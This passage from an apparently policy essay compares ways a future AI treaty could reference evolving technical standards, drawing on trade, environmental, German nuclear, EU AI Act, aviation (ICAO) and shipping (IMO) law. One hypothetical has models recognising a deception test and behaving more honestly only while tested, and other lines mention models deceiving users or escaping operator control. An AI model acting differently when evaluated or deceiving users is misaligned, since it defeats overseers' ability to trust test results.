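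The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (1994) contains a weaker duty that covers far more products. Article 2.4 requires members to use "relevant international standards" as a basis for their technical regulations if those standards exist or are about to be completed. A member can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security. Article 5.4 sets a similar duty for testing and certification.

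Under article 2.5, a regulation that serves such an aim and accords with the international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another member can try to rebut the presumption. A government that departs from the standard may have to justify its regulation if a trading partner asks. The duty in article 2.4 also applies to regulations that predate the agreement. In the *Sardines* dispute of 2002, the WTO's Appellate Body applied it to a European regulation from 1989, and Peru won the right to sell its fish as a kind of sardine.

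The trade agreement could weaken AI rules as well as strengthen them. If an international body published a lenient standard for AI testing, a government with stricter tests might have to defend them as necessary. It would have good arguments, since safety and security are both legitimate aims, and it is doubtful whether a model that people use over the internet counts as a product under the agreement. Still, an AI treaty should state expressly that its standards are a minimum, to avoid later disputes between parties.

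### Best available techniques

Environmental treaties often require "best available techniques" without listing them. The 1992 OSPAR Convention, on pollution of the north-east Atlantic, defines them as the latest processes, facilities or methods of operation that are practically suitable for limiting discharges. It adds that these "will change with time in the light of technological advances", economic and social factors, and scientific understanding. A factory that installed the best filter in 1992 may therefore need a better one today, although nobody has amended the definition.

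The word "available" limits a duty to use "best available techniques" by making cost relevant. The 2013 Minamata Convention on Mercury takes account of economic and technical considerations "for a given Party or a given facility". Two power stations in different countries can therefore comply with the same clause while releasing quite different amounts of mercury.

A further problem for AI is that the best available technique may not be good enough. A developer could use the best known method for preventing deception, comply fully, and still release a deceptive model. OSPAR addresses the equivalent problem with pollution by stating that if the best available techniques do not produce environmentally acceptable results, "additional measures have to be applied". An AI clause would need a similar requirement, and the additional measure would sometimes have to be withholding the model.

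### Due diligence that becomes stricter

A treaty can also require states to take proper care. The leading statement of how this duty changes over time is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). It concerns companies that explore for minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Each company needs a sponsoring state, which has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules.

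The chamber read this as a duty of due diligence. The state must pass suitable laws, enforce them and do its utmost to make the company comply, but it does not guarantee that the company will. A state that has done all this is not liable if the company causes damage anyway. The chamber called due diligence "a variable concept" because measures that were once sufficient may become inadequate in light of new scientific or technological knowledge. Riskier activities also require more care. A state breaches its duty if it disregards plausible signs of danger, even when the evidence is incomplete.

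The opinion shows how an old rule can become stricter without amendment. The older regulations, on exploration for metal-rich nodules, referred only to the "best technology" available to the company. Newer regulations for another kind of deposit, polymetallic sulphides, required "best environmental practices". The chamber concluded that the nodule regulations should be read in light of the newer ones, unless there was a specific reason not to.

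In May 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) returned to states' duty of care, describing it as "stringent" for greenhouse gas emissions. It did so in an advisory opinion, which is not binding but carries authority, as Cheigh (2024) explains in *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*.

Due diligence would suit an AI treaty in one respect, since a government could not defend outdated supervision by citing an outdated text. But a government may learn what the duty required only when a tribunal rules on it, possibly years after the event. The duty also gives governments little guidance without written detail. The seabed chamber noted that general international law does not specify what an environmental impact assessment must contain, so it looked to the seabed authority's regulations and recommendations. Due diligence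 therefore seems better suited to supplementing technical standards than to replacing them.

### The German formulas and the Kalkar reactor

German law distinguishes three open-ended formulas for technical safety, which differ in how quickly the required standard changes with new knowledge. The classic comparison of the three is in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

| Formula | What authorities and courts have to find out | Main drawback |
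|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners in the field accept | It lags behind new techniques |
| State of the art | What advanced practice can achieve, even if most practitioners have not adopted it | The facts are harder to establish |
| State of science and technology | What precautions current scientific knowledge shows to be necessary | The authority has to judge disputes among scientists |

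Germany's Atomic Energy Act used the third formula. A nuclear plant could get a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued. The appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

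The Constitutional Court upheld the Act because Parliament had itself made the basic decision to allow nuclear power and had set the essential conditions for a licence. Parliament did not have to specify every risk, because knowledge of the risks kept changing and the executive was better equipped to adjust the precautions. The court said that fixed rules, even if they could be written, would be "regression at the expense of safety". The open wording gave "dynamic protection" to people's fundamental rights, because the required precautions would improve along with the science. The court accepted that this wording also created some legal uncertainty.

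The judgment also held that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm becomes more serious, though the law did not demand absolute certainty. If new dangers emerged, parliament might have to reconsider its decision. Most importantly for AI, the German text states that the authority may not grant a licence if a scientifically necessary precaution is not yet technically possible. This goes further than a "best available techniques" standard, which usually requires only what industry can already do.

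The Kalkar formula would be attractive for advanced AI, where the science may show that a precaution is necessary before anyone knows how to implement it. But the formula relied on institutions that a treaty does not automatically have. A German authority had to grant a licence before the plant could run, neighbours could challenge the licence in court, and the court's interpretation applied throughout the country. Under a treaty, each government could judge the state of science for itself, and would be tempted to adopt whichever view favoured its own companies.

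### Who writes the standard and who can read it

A reference gives power to whoever controls the outside document. Private bodies write many technical standards, often relying on expertise from the companies that will have to follow them. These companies know the technology, which is useful, but their involvement also lets them influence how strict the rules are. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the European Commission for more transparency in how AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that a month earlier the Commission had proposed changes to speed up European standard-setting and give smaller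 companies more representation. It may be hard to do both, since wider consultation usually takes longer.

Standards can also cost money to read, because standards bodies often hold copyright in their documents and sell them. In 2012, by Bremer's figures, ASTM's toy standard cost $71, the international one about $210 and the European one about $379. A standard may also refer to others that the reader must then buy. These sums are trivial for an AI company but less so for a small charity that wants to check the company's compliance. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required disclosure of four European standards, mostly on toys, because they formed part of EU law. An AI treaty could avoid such disputes by referring only to documents that are free to read.

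A standard that a treaty refers to also has to be precise enough to apply. Engineers write many standards as advice, using "should" where a legislator would write "shall", because they expect readers to use judgement. If a treaty makes such a standard binding, it is unclear what counts as a breach. Negotiators should therefore check which sentences in a standard are requirements before referring to it.

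### The EU refers to standards nobody had written

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. It leaves much of the detail to later harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to use these standards, but if a company follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

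The European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

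The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The preamble gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in issuing guidance, in setting up national authorities and in preparing the "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt as a substitute for standards.

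In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which a later start date does not change.

The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, three years and five months after the request. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The year in its name marks a particular edition, so the presumption depends on a static reference that the Commission has to update. The other standards are still in development. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, which include the most capable ones. It points companies to its code of practice, which does not give them the same presumption.

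Legally, the high-risk duties could have started without the standards, since companies may show compliance by other means, but legislators decided that this would be too expensive and confusing. An AI treaty would probably face the same pressure to delay its duties, so it should specify what happens if the standards are late. Delaying the duties until the standards are ready gives companies that dislike the duties a reason to slow the drafting. If companies instead can't release systems until then, they have a reason to finish the drafting quickly, but also to accept a weak standard.

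### One clause in three forms

Suppose a treaty requires developers to test new models for deception, and an international institute has published a test called Protocol D. The negotiators could write the clause in three ways.

- **Static:** "No Party shall permit the release of a covered model unless the model has passed Protocol D, edition of 1 March 2027."
- **Dynamic:** "No Party shall permit the release of a covered model unless the model has passed Protocol D, as revised by the Institute from time to time."
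- **State of the art:** "No Party shall permit the release of a covered model unless the developer has shown, by methods that reflect the state of the art, that the model will not deceive its users in ways that could cause serious harm."

In June 2028, researchers show that new models recognise Protocol D and behave more honestly while taking it.

Under the static clause, every party must still require the test, and a model that passes can still go on sale. A government can add a better test at home, but it cannot complain if another government does not. Until the parties amend the clause, developers will keep paying for a test that everyone knows is useless.

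The dynamic clause also leaves the old test in place at first. Once the institute publishes a better edition, that edition binds every party immediately, even those that think it is worse. But the institute may have no better test and may withdraw Protocol D without replacing it. One government could then argue that no model can pass, so all releases must stop, and another that the requirement has lapsed. Adding one sentence to the clause would settle this: "If the Institute withdraws the Protocol without replacing it, no Party shall permit a release until a new edition is in force."

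The finding can change what the state-of-the-art clause requires without any new text. A pass on Protocol D is no longer convincing evidence, so the developer has to find something better or keep the model unreleased. How soon this happens depends on the clause's wording. If the negotiators had written "generally accepted rules of technology", Protocol D might remain sufficient until most testers had abandoned it. Under "state of the art", it would probably stop being sufficient once leading testers were using a better method. Under "state of science and technology", it would stop being sufficient as soon as the finding was scientifically sound, even if nobody had a replacement. But in June 2028 the finding might rest on a single paper. The developer's government could call it preliminary while another government called it decisive, and the clause would not settle which was right.

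## Aviation: annexes adopted by a council, with notified differences

The 1944 Chicago Convention lets the ICAO Council set technical standards even when governments disagree. The Council, whose member states the full membership elects every three years, adopts standards by vote, and states do not have to ratify them. A government that cannot or will not follow a standard may depart from it if it notifies the others. By ICAO's count, there are now more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures, in 19 annexes and six supplementary volumes. The method clearly produces rules, but it is harder to establish how far states follow them and whether they give notice when they don't.

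### From a missing airliner to a standard

In March 2014 Malaysia Airlines flight 370 vanished with 239 people on board, and search teams spent the first days in the wrong sea. Governments wanted airliners in distress to report their position automatically, and the resulting standard, on "autonomous distress tracking", requires new large aircraft to do so at least once a minute.

A standard like this passes through seven steps.

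1. A state, an international organisation or a part of ICAO raises a problem. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of experts whom states nominate and the Council appoints, has to approve the work before anyone starts drafting, according to IFATCA's *Making SARPs*, a guide by the air traffic controllers' federation.
2. A panel of specialists drafts the text.
3. ICAO sends the draft to all 193 member states, which should have at least three months to comment.
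4. The Commission considers the replies and, under article 57 of the convention, recommends a text to the Council.
5. The Council votes. Article 37 lists the subjects ICAO may regulate, from runway markings to accident investigation, and article 54 gives the Council the task of adopting the standards. Article 90 requires the votes of two thirds of its members, which is 24 in a Council of 36 and 27 in one enlarged to 40.
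6. States have at least three months to register disapproval. Only a majority of the whole membership, 97 states, can stop the standard.
7. If they don't, the standard takes legal effect on its "effective date". States have to apply it in practice from a later "applicability date".

When the Council adopts an amendment in March, the effective date is typically in July and the applicability date in November. Standards that require new equipment can have applicability dates several years away.

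No amendment is known to have failed at the disapproval stage. Ninety-seven governments would have to write in against a text that two thirds of the ICAO Council had just approved, and most governments do not respond at all. Governments exercise political control before the Council votes. In January 2026, for example, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) asked EU governments to agree a common position on an amendment to Annex 13, which covers accident investigation. They did so on 17 March in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/714* (2026), in time for the ICAO Council's next session.

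ICAO estimates that the process typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption, but it can be shorter or longer depending on priority. Distress tracking fits the estimate well, as the Council adopted the standard in March 2016, two years after flight 370 disappeared.

### Dates that nobody could meet

Adopting the standard took less time than putting it into practice. The Council originally required distress tracking on large aircraft built from January 2021, but it postponed the date twice. The requirement applied from January 2025, almost eleven years after the accident.

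In a 2022 paper for the ICAO Assembly, the United States and Thailand complained that some applicability dates were "not achievable from the outset". Their examples were distress tracking, cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound, electronic licences for aviation staff, and new performance requirements for communication and surveillance. Manufacturers had to design the equipment, regulators had to write and enforce national rules, and distress tracking also needed a new database of aircraft positions. The pandemic then disrupted supply chains. ICAO had underestimated how these steps depended on one another, and it needs another amendment to change a date it has published.

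The two governments suggested mapping such dependencies in advance and splitting large standards into smaller ones with staggered dates. They also suggested that ICAO could first issue an uncertain rule as a recommended practice and later turn it into a standard. This would suit AI well. A new test for deception could be recommended for a year while several developers tried it, and become compulsory only if it worked.

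A new AI testing rule could apply much sooner after adoption than a rule about cockpit equipment, because AI developers do not have to refit thousands of aircraft. But ICAO also limits how often its rules change. Under the Assembly policy that the United States and Thailand wanted to revise, no annex should change more than once in a calendar year, and the Council should normally leave six months between applicability dates. These limits help governments that have to rewrite their own regulations each time an annex changes. If an AI test stopped working in June, though, a once-a-year limit could delay its replacement until the following year, even if the replacement were ready.

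### Standards, recommended practices and the right to depart

The annexes contain standards and recommended practices. A standard is a specification whose uniform application ICAO regards as "necessary" for the safety or regularity of international flight, and states "will conform" to it. A recommended practice is one whose uniform application ICAO regards as "desirable", and states "will endeavour to conform" to it. A state that ignores a recommended practice has no legal duty to report this, although the Assembly urges it to.

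Even a standard binds less strictly than a treaty article. Article 38 allows a state to depart from a standard if it finds full compliance impracticable or considers different rules necessary. The state needs no permission, and the departure can last indefinitely, but it must immediately give ICAO a notice, called a notified difference. When the Council amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules to match has sixty days from the amendment's adoption to give notice. The Council must then tell all other states.

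Under this arrangement, a state may depart from a standard in an annex, and everyone can find out about the difference, provided that the state's notice is accurate and arrives before others need the information.

### How completely states report their differences

ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, a 2013 paper from the Council to the Assembly, is the best available account of how states use article 38. It called their reporting of differences "far from satisfactory". Most of the states that failed to report properly had no effective procedure for finding out where their rules differed from ICAO's. Of the states ICAO had audited, 52 per cent had no formal training programme for the staff involved. Officials were often unsure what counted as a difference, particularly when they worked from a translation. Frequent amendments made reporting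 harder, because a small aviation authority might still be comparing its rules with the last version when the next one arrived.

ICAO was also slow to publish differences. It issued them in paper supplements, some of which appeared 8 to 45 months after the amendment became applicable, with an average delay of 22 months. The Council admitted that such delays may have discouraged states from reporting differences at all. ICAO has since moved to electronic filing, which should have shortened the wait.

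These findings are thirteen years old. The draft resolution in the 2022 paper still notes that many states have difficulty keeping pace with amendments, but it repeats wording from 2013, so it is weak evidence that nothing has improved. Both texts also mention that states are reporting more differences. This could mean that more states depart from the standards or that more of them report it when they do.

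A more serious problem is that a state with no notified difference may comply fully or may never have checked. The Council also found that states had more difficulty interpreting standards that set a required performance without prescribing how to reach it. Goal-based rules for AI would make this worse. A government can tell more easily whether its law requires 25-hour voice recorders than whether its regulator demands sufficiently convincing safety cases.

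### Why states mostly comply

The annexes have a good deal of force even though countries may depart from any standard, because airlines need other countries to let them in.

Article 33 requires states to recognise one another's certificates for aircraft and crew, provided that the requirements for those certificates at least match ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft falls short of an airworthiness standard, or a pilot falls short of a licensing standard, article 39 requires the shortcomings to be listed on or with the certificate or licence. Under article 40, that aircraft or pilot may then fly internationally only with the permission of each state they enter. A government can therefore set lower standards at home, but its airlines may lose foreign routes as a result.

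Article 41 of the convention exempts aircraft types from a new airworthiness standard if their makers submit the prototype for certification before the third anniversary of the standard's adoption. Aircraft designers need this time, but the same rule for AI would exempt several generations of models.

A certificate's reliability depends on the authority that issued it, so ICAO audits these authorities. Its audit programme has covered all member states since 1999. Auditors work through several hundred questions on subjects including a country's aviation law, inspectors, licensing and accident investigations. The country's "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. The world average was a little under 70 per cent in the early 2020s, so the typical state had significant gaps decades after joining. The score gives a missing form the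 same weight as a missing inspector, so ICAO also issues a separate warning when it finds a significant safety concern. The score measures how well a state supervises aviation, which is related to but distinct from how safe its airlines are.

The harshest penalties come from individual governments. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether foreign authorities supervise their airlines to ICAO standards. If an authority fails, its airlines cannot open new routes to the United States. Thailand was in the failing category from December 2015 to April 2025, and during that time it co-sponsored the American paper on unachievable dates. The European Union goes further by banning airlines, which it names in a published list.

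ICAO's own powers are much weaker. Article 54 requires the Council to report infractions of the convention to member states, and to tell the Assembly if a state takes no action after a warning. How to do this is apparently still open to debate after eight decades, because ICAO's *LC40 Documentation*, the list of papers for its Legal Committee's 2026 session, includes an Iranian proposal to develop a uniform procedure for identifying and reporting infractions.

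### The dangerous goods instructions

ICAO has a faster way to update its rules on the transport of dangerous goods. Annex 18 contains the general duties, such as classifying and packing dangerous cargo properly. It also requires states to secure compliance with a much longer document, the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods by Air, including any amendments that ICAO issues while an edition is in use. This is a dynamic reference, but the Council controls both documents, which is a safeguard that references to private standards usually lack.

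The Council approves the instructions by a simple majority of its members. The two-thirds vote and disapproval period in Article 90 apply only to the annexes. States can still adopt different rules, and they notify ICAO of these for publication with the instructions.

A new edition appears every two years, so ordinary corrections can wait a long time. In October 2024, Gillett drew the dangerous goods experts' attention to ambiguities about who is responsible for classifying explosives (*Procedures for the Classification of Explosives*, 2024). The experts were already working on the 2027–2028 edition.

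Urgent changes move much faster, as the recent rules on power banks show. In January 2025 a fire destroyed an aircraft, probably after a lithium-ion battery in an overhead compartment short-circuited, according to ICAO's *Information Related to Addendum No. 1*. ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel analysed the risk at a meeting in October. The Air Navigation Commission endorsed the panel's recommendations with some revisions, and the Council approved them on 27 March 2026. The change to ICAO's *Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods by Air* (2026) applied the same day. Passengers may now carry no more than two power banks and must not recharge them on board. The instructions also recommend, but do not require, that passengers not use power banks to charge other devices.

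The process took fourteen months from the fire and less than six from the panel's meeting, but this speed meant short notice. ICAO announced the limits on the day they took effect, and its bulletin on the details, *Amendment to the Technical Instructions* (2026), is dated 7 April, eleven days later. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Changes to rules on the carriage of lithium cells/batteries and power banks* treats 27 March as the effective date. A country can keep up if its law refers to the instructions as amended, but one whose law names a fixed edition, as US regulations do, has to amend its own rules first.

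The instructions require each battery to be of a type that passes the tests in a United Nations manual, which a different committee maintains. An AI treaty could use the same layers, with general duties in an annex, release conditions in a set of instructions and test protocols in a manual. Each layer would need its own limits on what it may decide, because a committee that can rewrite a test protocol by simple majority can also make the test easier to pass, and a government that reads only the annex would not notice.

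### An annex that stopped changing

The 1991 convention on marking plastic explosives, another ICAO treaty, has an annex with a workable amendment procedure that states have hardly used. In *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee* (2025), Piera Valdés traces what went wrong.

In December 1988 a bomb made of Semtex, a plastic explosive that airport equipment could hardly detect, destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Within 27 months, states adopted an ICAO treaty that requires manufacturers to add a detectable chemical marker to plastic explosives. No other ICAO treaty has gone from start to adoption so quickly, though this one took seven more years to enter into force. It now has 156 parties.

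A Technical Annex lists the approved markers and their minimum concentrations. A commission of 15 to 19 explosives experts can propose changes to it. States have 90 days to comment, after which the Council may circulate a proposal for adoption. If fewer than five states object within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days later, but a state that objected is not bound by it unless it later consents. These periods add up to about a year. Five objections, from about 3 per cent of the parties, are enough to return the proposal to the commission, whereas blocking a change to an ordinary ICAO annex takes objections from half the membership.

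States have amended the Technical Annex twice, removing a marker in 2002 and revising a minimum concentration in 2005. The commission has recommended nothing of substance since then. The convention provided for a meeting every year, but in 2020 the Council acknowledged that the commission had not met for a decade.

The treaty's narrow scope was a bigger obstacle than its amendment procedure. Amending the annex could change the list of markers, but the main text confined the treaty to plastic explosives, and attackers increasingly turned to improvised bombs made from ordinary chemicals. Airports bought scanners that rely only partly on the markers. Another ICAO working group with a wider mandate took over most of the useful technical work, which left the commission with little to do.

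Some delegations had foreseen this in 1991 and wanted the convention to cover other explosives. The Soviet Union, the United States, China and others refused, because the research covered only plastic and sheet explosives and because they wanted quick ratification. Piera Valdés considers the narrow treaty a reasonable response to the emergency. The negotiators also left an amendment clause out of the main text, which is harder to defend. Several delegations thought the general law of treaties was enough. Widening the convention would now require ICAO's full treaty-making process. ICAO's Legal Committee had the future of the commission on its agenda in 2026.

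In 1991, Japan proposed that amendments to the main text require ratification by two thirds of the parties, including at least five states that produce plastic explosives. Germany and the United States opposed the proposal. A similar clause deserves consideration for an AI treaty because it would ensure that a new rule covered at least some of the countries with leading developers. It would also give those countries a collective veto, and if only two or three countries counted as producers, each might have its own veto.

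ICAO cannot inspect explosives factories or verify that states have destroyed unmarked stocks. Piera Valdés contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors. Information about national laws is also poor. The latest comprehensive figures are from 2000, when only fifty states had passed legislation to implement the aviation security treaties.

An AI treaty could easily repeat the mistake about scope. Suppose its main text covered only "language models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations". A council could update the tests for such models every month, and the treaty would still not cover a dangerous system that had a different design or needed less computation. The definition of a covered system should therefore be in a part of the treaty that the council can change, even though states will see the definition as political.

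### A right to depart from AI standards

ICAO's procedure would meet several needs of an AI treaty. A council with expert panels wouldn't have to wait for parliaments to replace a test that doesn't work, and test protocols in a separate volume could change as quickly as the power bank rules did. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed auditing countries' AI regulators on ICAO's model. The convention also bars Council representatives from having a financial interest in an international airline. A similar rule would be worth adopting for AI, where many experts work for the companies concerned.

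It is much more doubtful that an AI agreement should let states depart from its standards. In aviation, a state that lowers its standards mainly endangers people on its own airlines and risks those airlines' access to foreign routes. It can harm others too, since aircraft crash abroad and collide with foreign aircraft, but the damage from one crash is limited, and other governments can keep the airline out. A badly supervised AI developer could cause far more harm. If its model helped somebody make a pathogen, or escaped its operators' control, other countries could not protect their people by banning the model.

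Market access is also a weaker source of pressure in AI than in aviation. The United States can put pressure on Thailand's aviation authority because Thai airlines want to fly to America. In AI, the countries most worth pressuring are those with the leading developers, and these include the largest markets. A small country that shut out a leading developer's models would probably hurt itself more than the developer.

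There is still a serious case for keeping some right to depart. States accept a two-thirds vote on aviation standards partly because they can opt out, a trade that Bélanger and Morin also found in environmental treaties. Without that right, the leading AI states might insist on a veto, or agree only to standards that their companies already met. A government that wants to depart may do so whether or not the treaty allows it, and other countries can at least learn from an open notice which safeguard is missing.

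The Chicago Convention's combination of articles 12 and 38 would suit AI better than article 38 alone. Under article 12, the rules of the air over the high seas are those set under the convention, and a state cannot replace them with its own. Aircraft from every country share that airspace and no government controls it, so one state's exceptions would endanger everyone. An AI treaty could likewise forbid departures from a few duties whose breach could do harm worldwide, such as protecting the most capable models from theft and refusing release when the assessor is not satisfied. States could still depart from other requirements, such as the format of an audit report.

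For those other duties, the state should give notice before the developer releases the model, explaining its reasons and what it requires instead. If the notice came sixty days after a change in the standard, the model might already have millions of users. The treaty should also treat a state that sends no notice as having declared full compliance, and let inspectors test that declaration. Otherwise, many governments would probably send no notice because nobody had compared their rules with the standard, a problem ICAO described in aviation in 2013.

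The hardest bargaining would be over the list of duties that states may not depart from. If the council could add to the list by a two-thirds vote, a state that lost the vote would have to obey or leave the treaty. If only a formal amendment could change the list, the most important rules would again be the slowest to update.

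## Shipping: codes that bind unless enough states object

A state can depart from most aviation standards at any time if it gives notice. Governments chose a stricter arrangement for technical rules on shipping. At IMO, the UN agency for shipping, a government that does not object to a new rule by a set date is treated as having accepted it. If enough governments object in time, the rule does not take effect for any state.

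### Six sets of amendments that never took effect

The main safety treaty for merchant ships is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which covers hulls, fire protection, lifeboats, radio and much else. The 1960 version required explicit acceptance, meaning that an amendment took effect only after enough states had actively accepted it. The threshold, according to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960* (1960), was two thirds of the parties, including two thirds of the governments on IMO's Maritime Safety Committee. Governments adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to enter into force.

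Most governments probably did not object to these amendments but, as with the extra seats on ICAO's Council, had little reason to hurry. The number of acceptances required also rose as more states joined, because an amendment needed two thirds of the parties. An amendment therefore usually needed more acceptances than the convention itself had needed to enter into force.

Governments solved this by writing a new convention, SOLAS 1974, which included all six sets of amendments. It entered into force on 25 May 1980, so rules that governments had agreed in 1966 became binding fourteen years later. For most of its technical annex, the new convention replaced explicit acceptance with tacit acceptance, a procedure in which an amendment becomes binding on a set date unless enough states object before then. According to IMO, amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

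### The formula

The table compares the procedures in SOLAS and MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships. The SOLAS procedure is from i-law's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2004). South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986), published by acts.co.za, reproduces the MARPOL text. Both treaties use gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, to weight states.

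| | SOLAS, article VIII | MARPOL, article 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the committee considers a proposal | Six months | Six months |
| Votes needed to adopt | Two thirds of parties present and voting, with at least a third of all parties present | Two thirds of parties present and voting |
| Time to object | Two years, or another period of at least one year | At least ten months |
| Objections that stop the amendment | More than a third of parties, or parties with at least 50 per cent of world gross tonnage | At least a third of parties, or parties with at least 50 per cent of world gross tonnage |
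| Entry into force | Six months after acceptance | Six months after acceptance |
| Where explicit acceptance still applies | The articles and chapter I of the annex | The articles, new annexes, and any annex amendment for which the committee chooses it |

SOLAS had 162 parties in May 2016, according to the University of Oslo's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1974). At that size, a meeting of 54 governments could adopt an amendment by 36 votes to 18, and 55 governments would then have to object to stop it. In practice, attendance is much higher. At the committee's May 2026 session, 125 governments took part in adopting the SOLAS amendments, and every vote was unanimous.

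An amendment that enters into force does not bind a state that objected to it, but other governments no longer have to honour that state's ship certificates on the matter in question. A government that accepts the rule but needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, and other governments must still honour its certificates. States that join SOLAS later join the text as amended, so new members do not create more versions of the treaty.

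### A real amendment with invented objections

In May 2026 the committee adopted an amendment to SOLAS to introduce VDES, a radio system for exchanging data between ships and the shore. VDES authenticates messages, which should make it harder to fake a ship's position. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, IMO circulated the draft in autumn 2025, and the amendment will count as accepted on 1 July 2027 and enter into force on 1 January 2028.

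The objections below are invented, and they assume 162 parties.

- **Twenty governments with 12 per cent of world tonnage object in March 2027.** The amendment enters into force for the other 142. The twenty keep the old rules, and foreign ports may disregard their certificates on this equipment.
- **Fifty-four governments with 10 per cent of tonnage object.** This is exactly a third, and SOLAS requires more than a third, so the amendment survives. Under MARPOL it would fail.
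- **Five governments with 51 per cent of tonnage object.** The amendment fails for everyone, although 157 governments said nothing.
- **One government gives notice in December 2027 that it needs another year.** It can wait until 1 January 2029, and other governments must go on accepting its certificates.

The third case is more plausible than it looks, because the three largest ship registers, those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, together hold well over a third of world tonnage, mostly for owners based elsewhere.

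In practice, objections seldom stop an amendment. The University of Oregon's *Amendments To Annex III of the Protocol of 1978* records a typical case, a MARPOL amendment on identifying harmful packaged substances. IMO received no objection by the deadline of 1 September 2015, and the amendment took effect six months later.

### How a code becomes binding

SOLAS leaves much of its detail to separate codes, on subjects such as life-saving equipment and high-speed craft. A code can begin as a recommendation and become mandatory when governments amend SOLAS to require ships to comply with it. The regulation that names the code also covers later amendments to it, provided that they follow the amendment procedure in article VIII. This is a dynamic reference with a safeguard, because each revision must pass the same objection period as a change to SOLAS itself.

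IMO first issued the International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code as a recommendation in 1965. In 2002 governments amended chapter VII of SOLAS to make the code mandatory from January 2004. By then it had been in use for almost forty years, so the amendment mostly turned existing practice into law.

Governments revise the dangerous goods code every two years. For the latest revision, number 43-26, a specialist sub-committee agreed the changes, a technical group finalised the text and IMO circulated it. No government commented on the draft before the Maritime Safety Committee adopted it unanimously in May 2026. It becomes mandatory on 1 January 2028, but governments can apply all or part of it from 1 January 2027. An AI treaty should also allow early application, since a government that already has the new text has no reason to keep enforcing a test it knows is useless.

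Under IMO guidance, most SOLAS amendments enter into force only on 1 January of every fourth year, and governments have to adopt them at least eighteen months earlier. The next dates are in 2028 and 2032. The May 2026 session was the last chance to adopt amendments for 2028, so one adopted in December 2026 would normally wait until January 2032. This four-year cycle spares shipyards and small administrations a constant stream of changes. IMO exempts the dangerous goods code from it, and the committee can make other exceptions. For example, Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report* gives 1 July 2028 as the expected date for a set of changes to the gas carrier code.

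Almost no states object after a text is adopted, so the last real check comes just before adoption. In May 2026 a drafting group noticed that a new table in the life-saving appliances code might have unintended consequences for equipment on existing ships. The committee adopted the other amendments and postponed the table to its next session.

### Auditing the rules that private bodies write

IMO also relies on classification societies, which are private organisations that inspect ships, to write the detailed construction rules for the hulls of large oil tankers and bulk carriers. SOLAS sets goals that those rules have to meet, and IMO sends auditors to check whether they do.

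The 2025 audits covered 14 societies. Auditors had earlier found ten failures in the rules of Indonesia's society, Biro Klasifikasi Indonesia, and now considered all ten corrected. One government doubted that the society had corrected the failure concerning the wave data used to calculate hull strength. The society appeared to still be using a newer edition of an industry recommendation without having documented the effects of the change. The committee accepted the audit report but asked the auditors to clarify this point.

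This would be a useful addition to a dynamic reference in an AI treaty. Several institutes could write their own test protocols, and treaty auditors would check each protocol, and each revision, against the treaty's goals. But the audits would have to be much faster than IMO's. The 2025 round reviewed changes that the societies had reported for 2022 to 2024, and at that pace an AI protocol could be obsolete before its audit began.

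### Port state control

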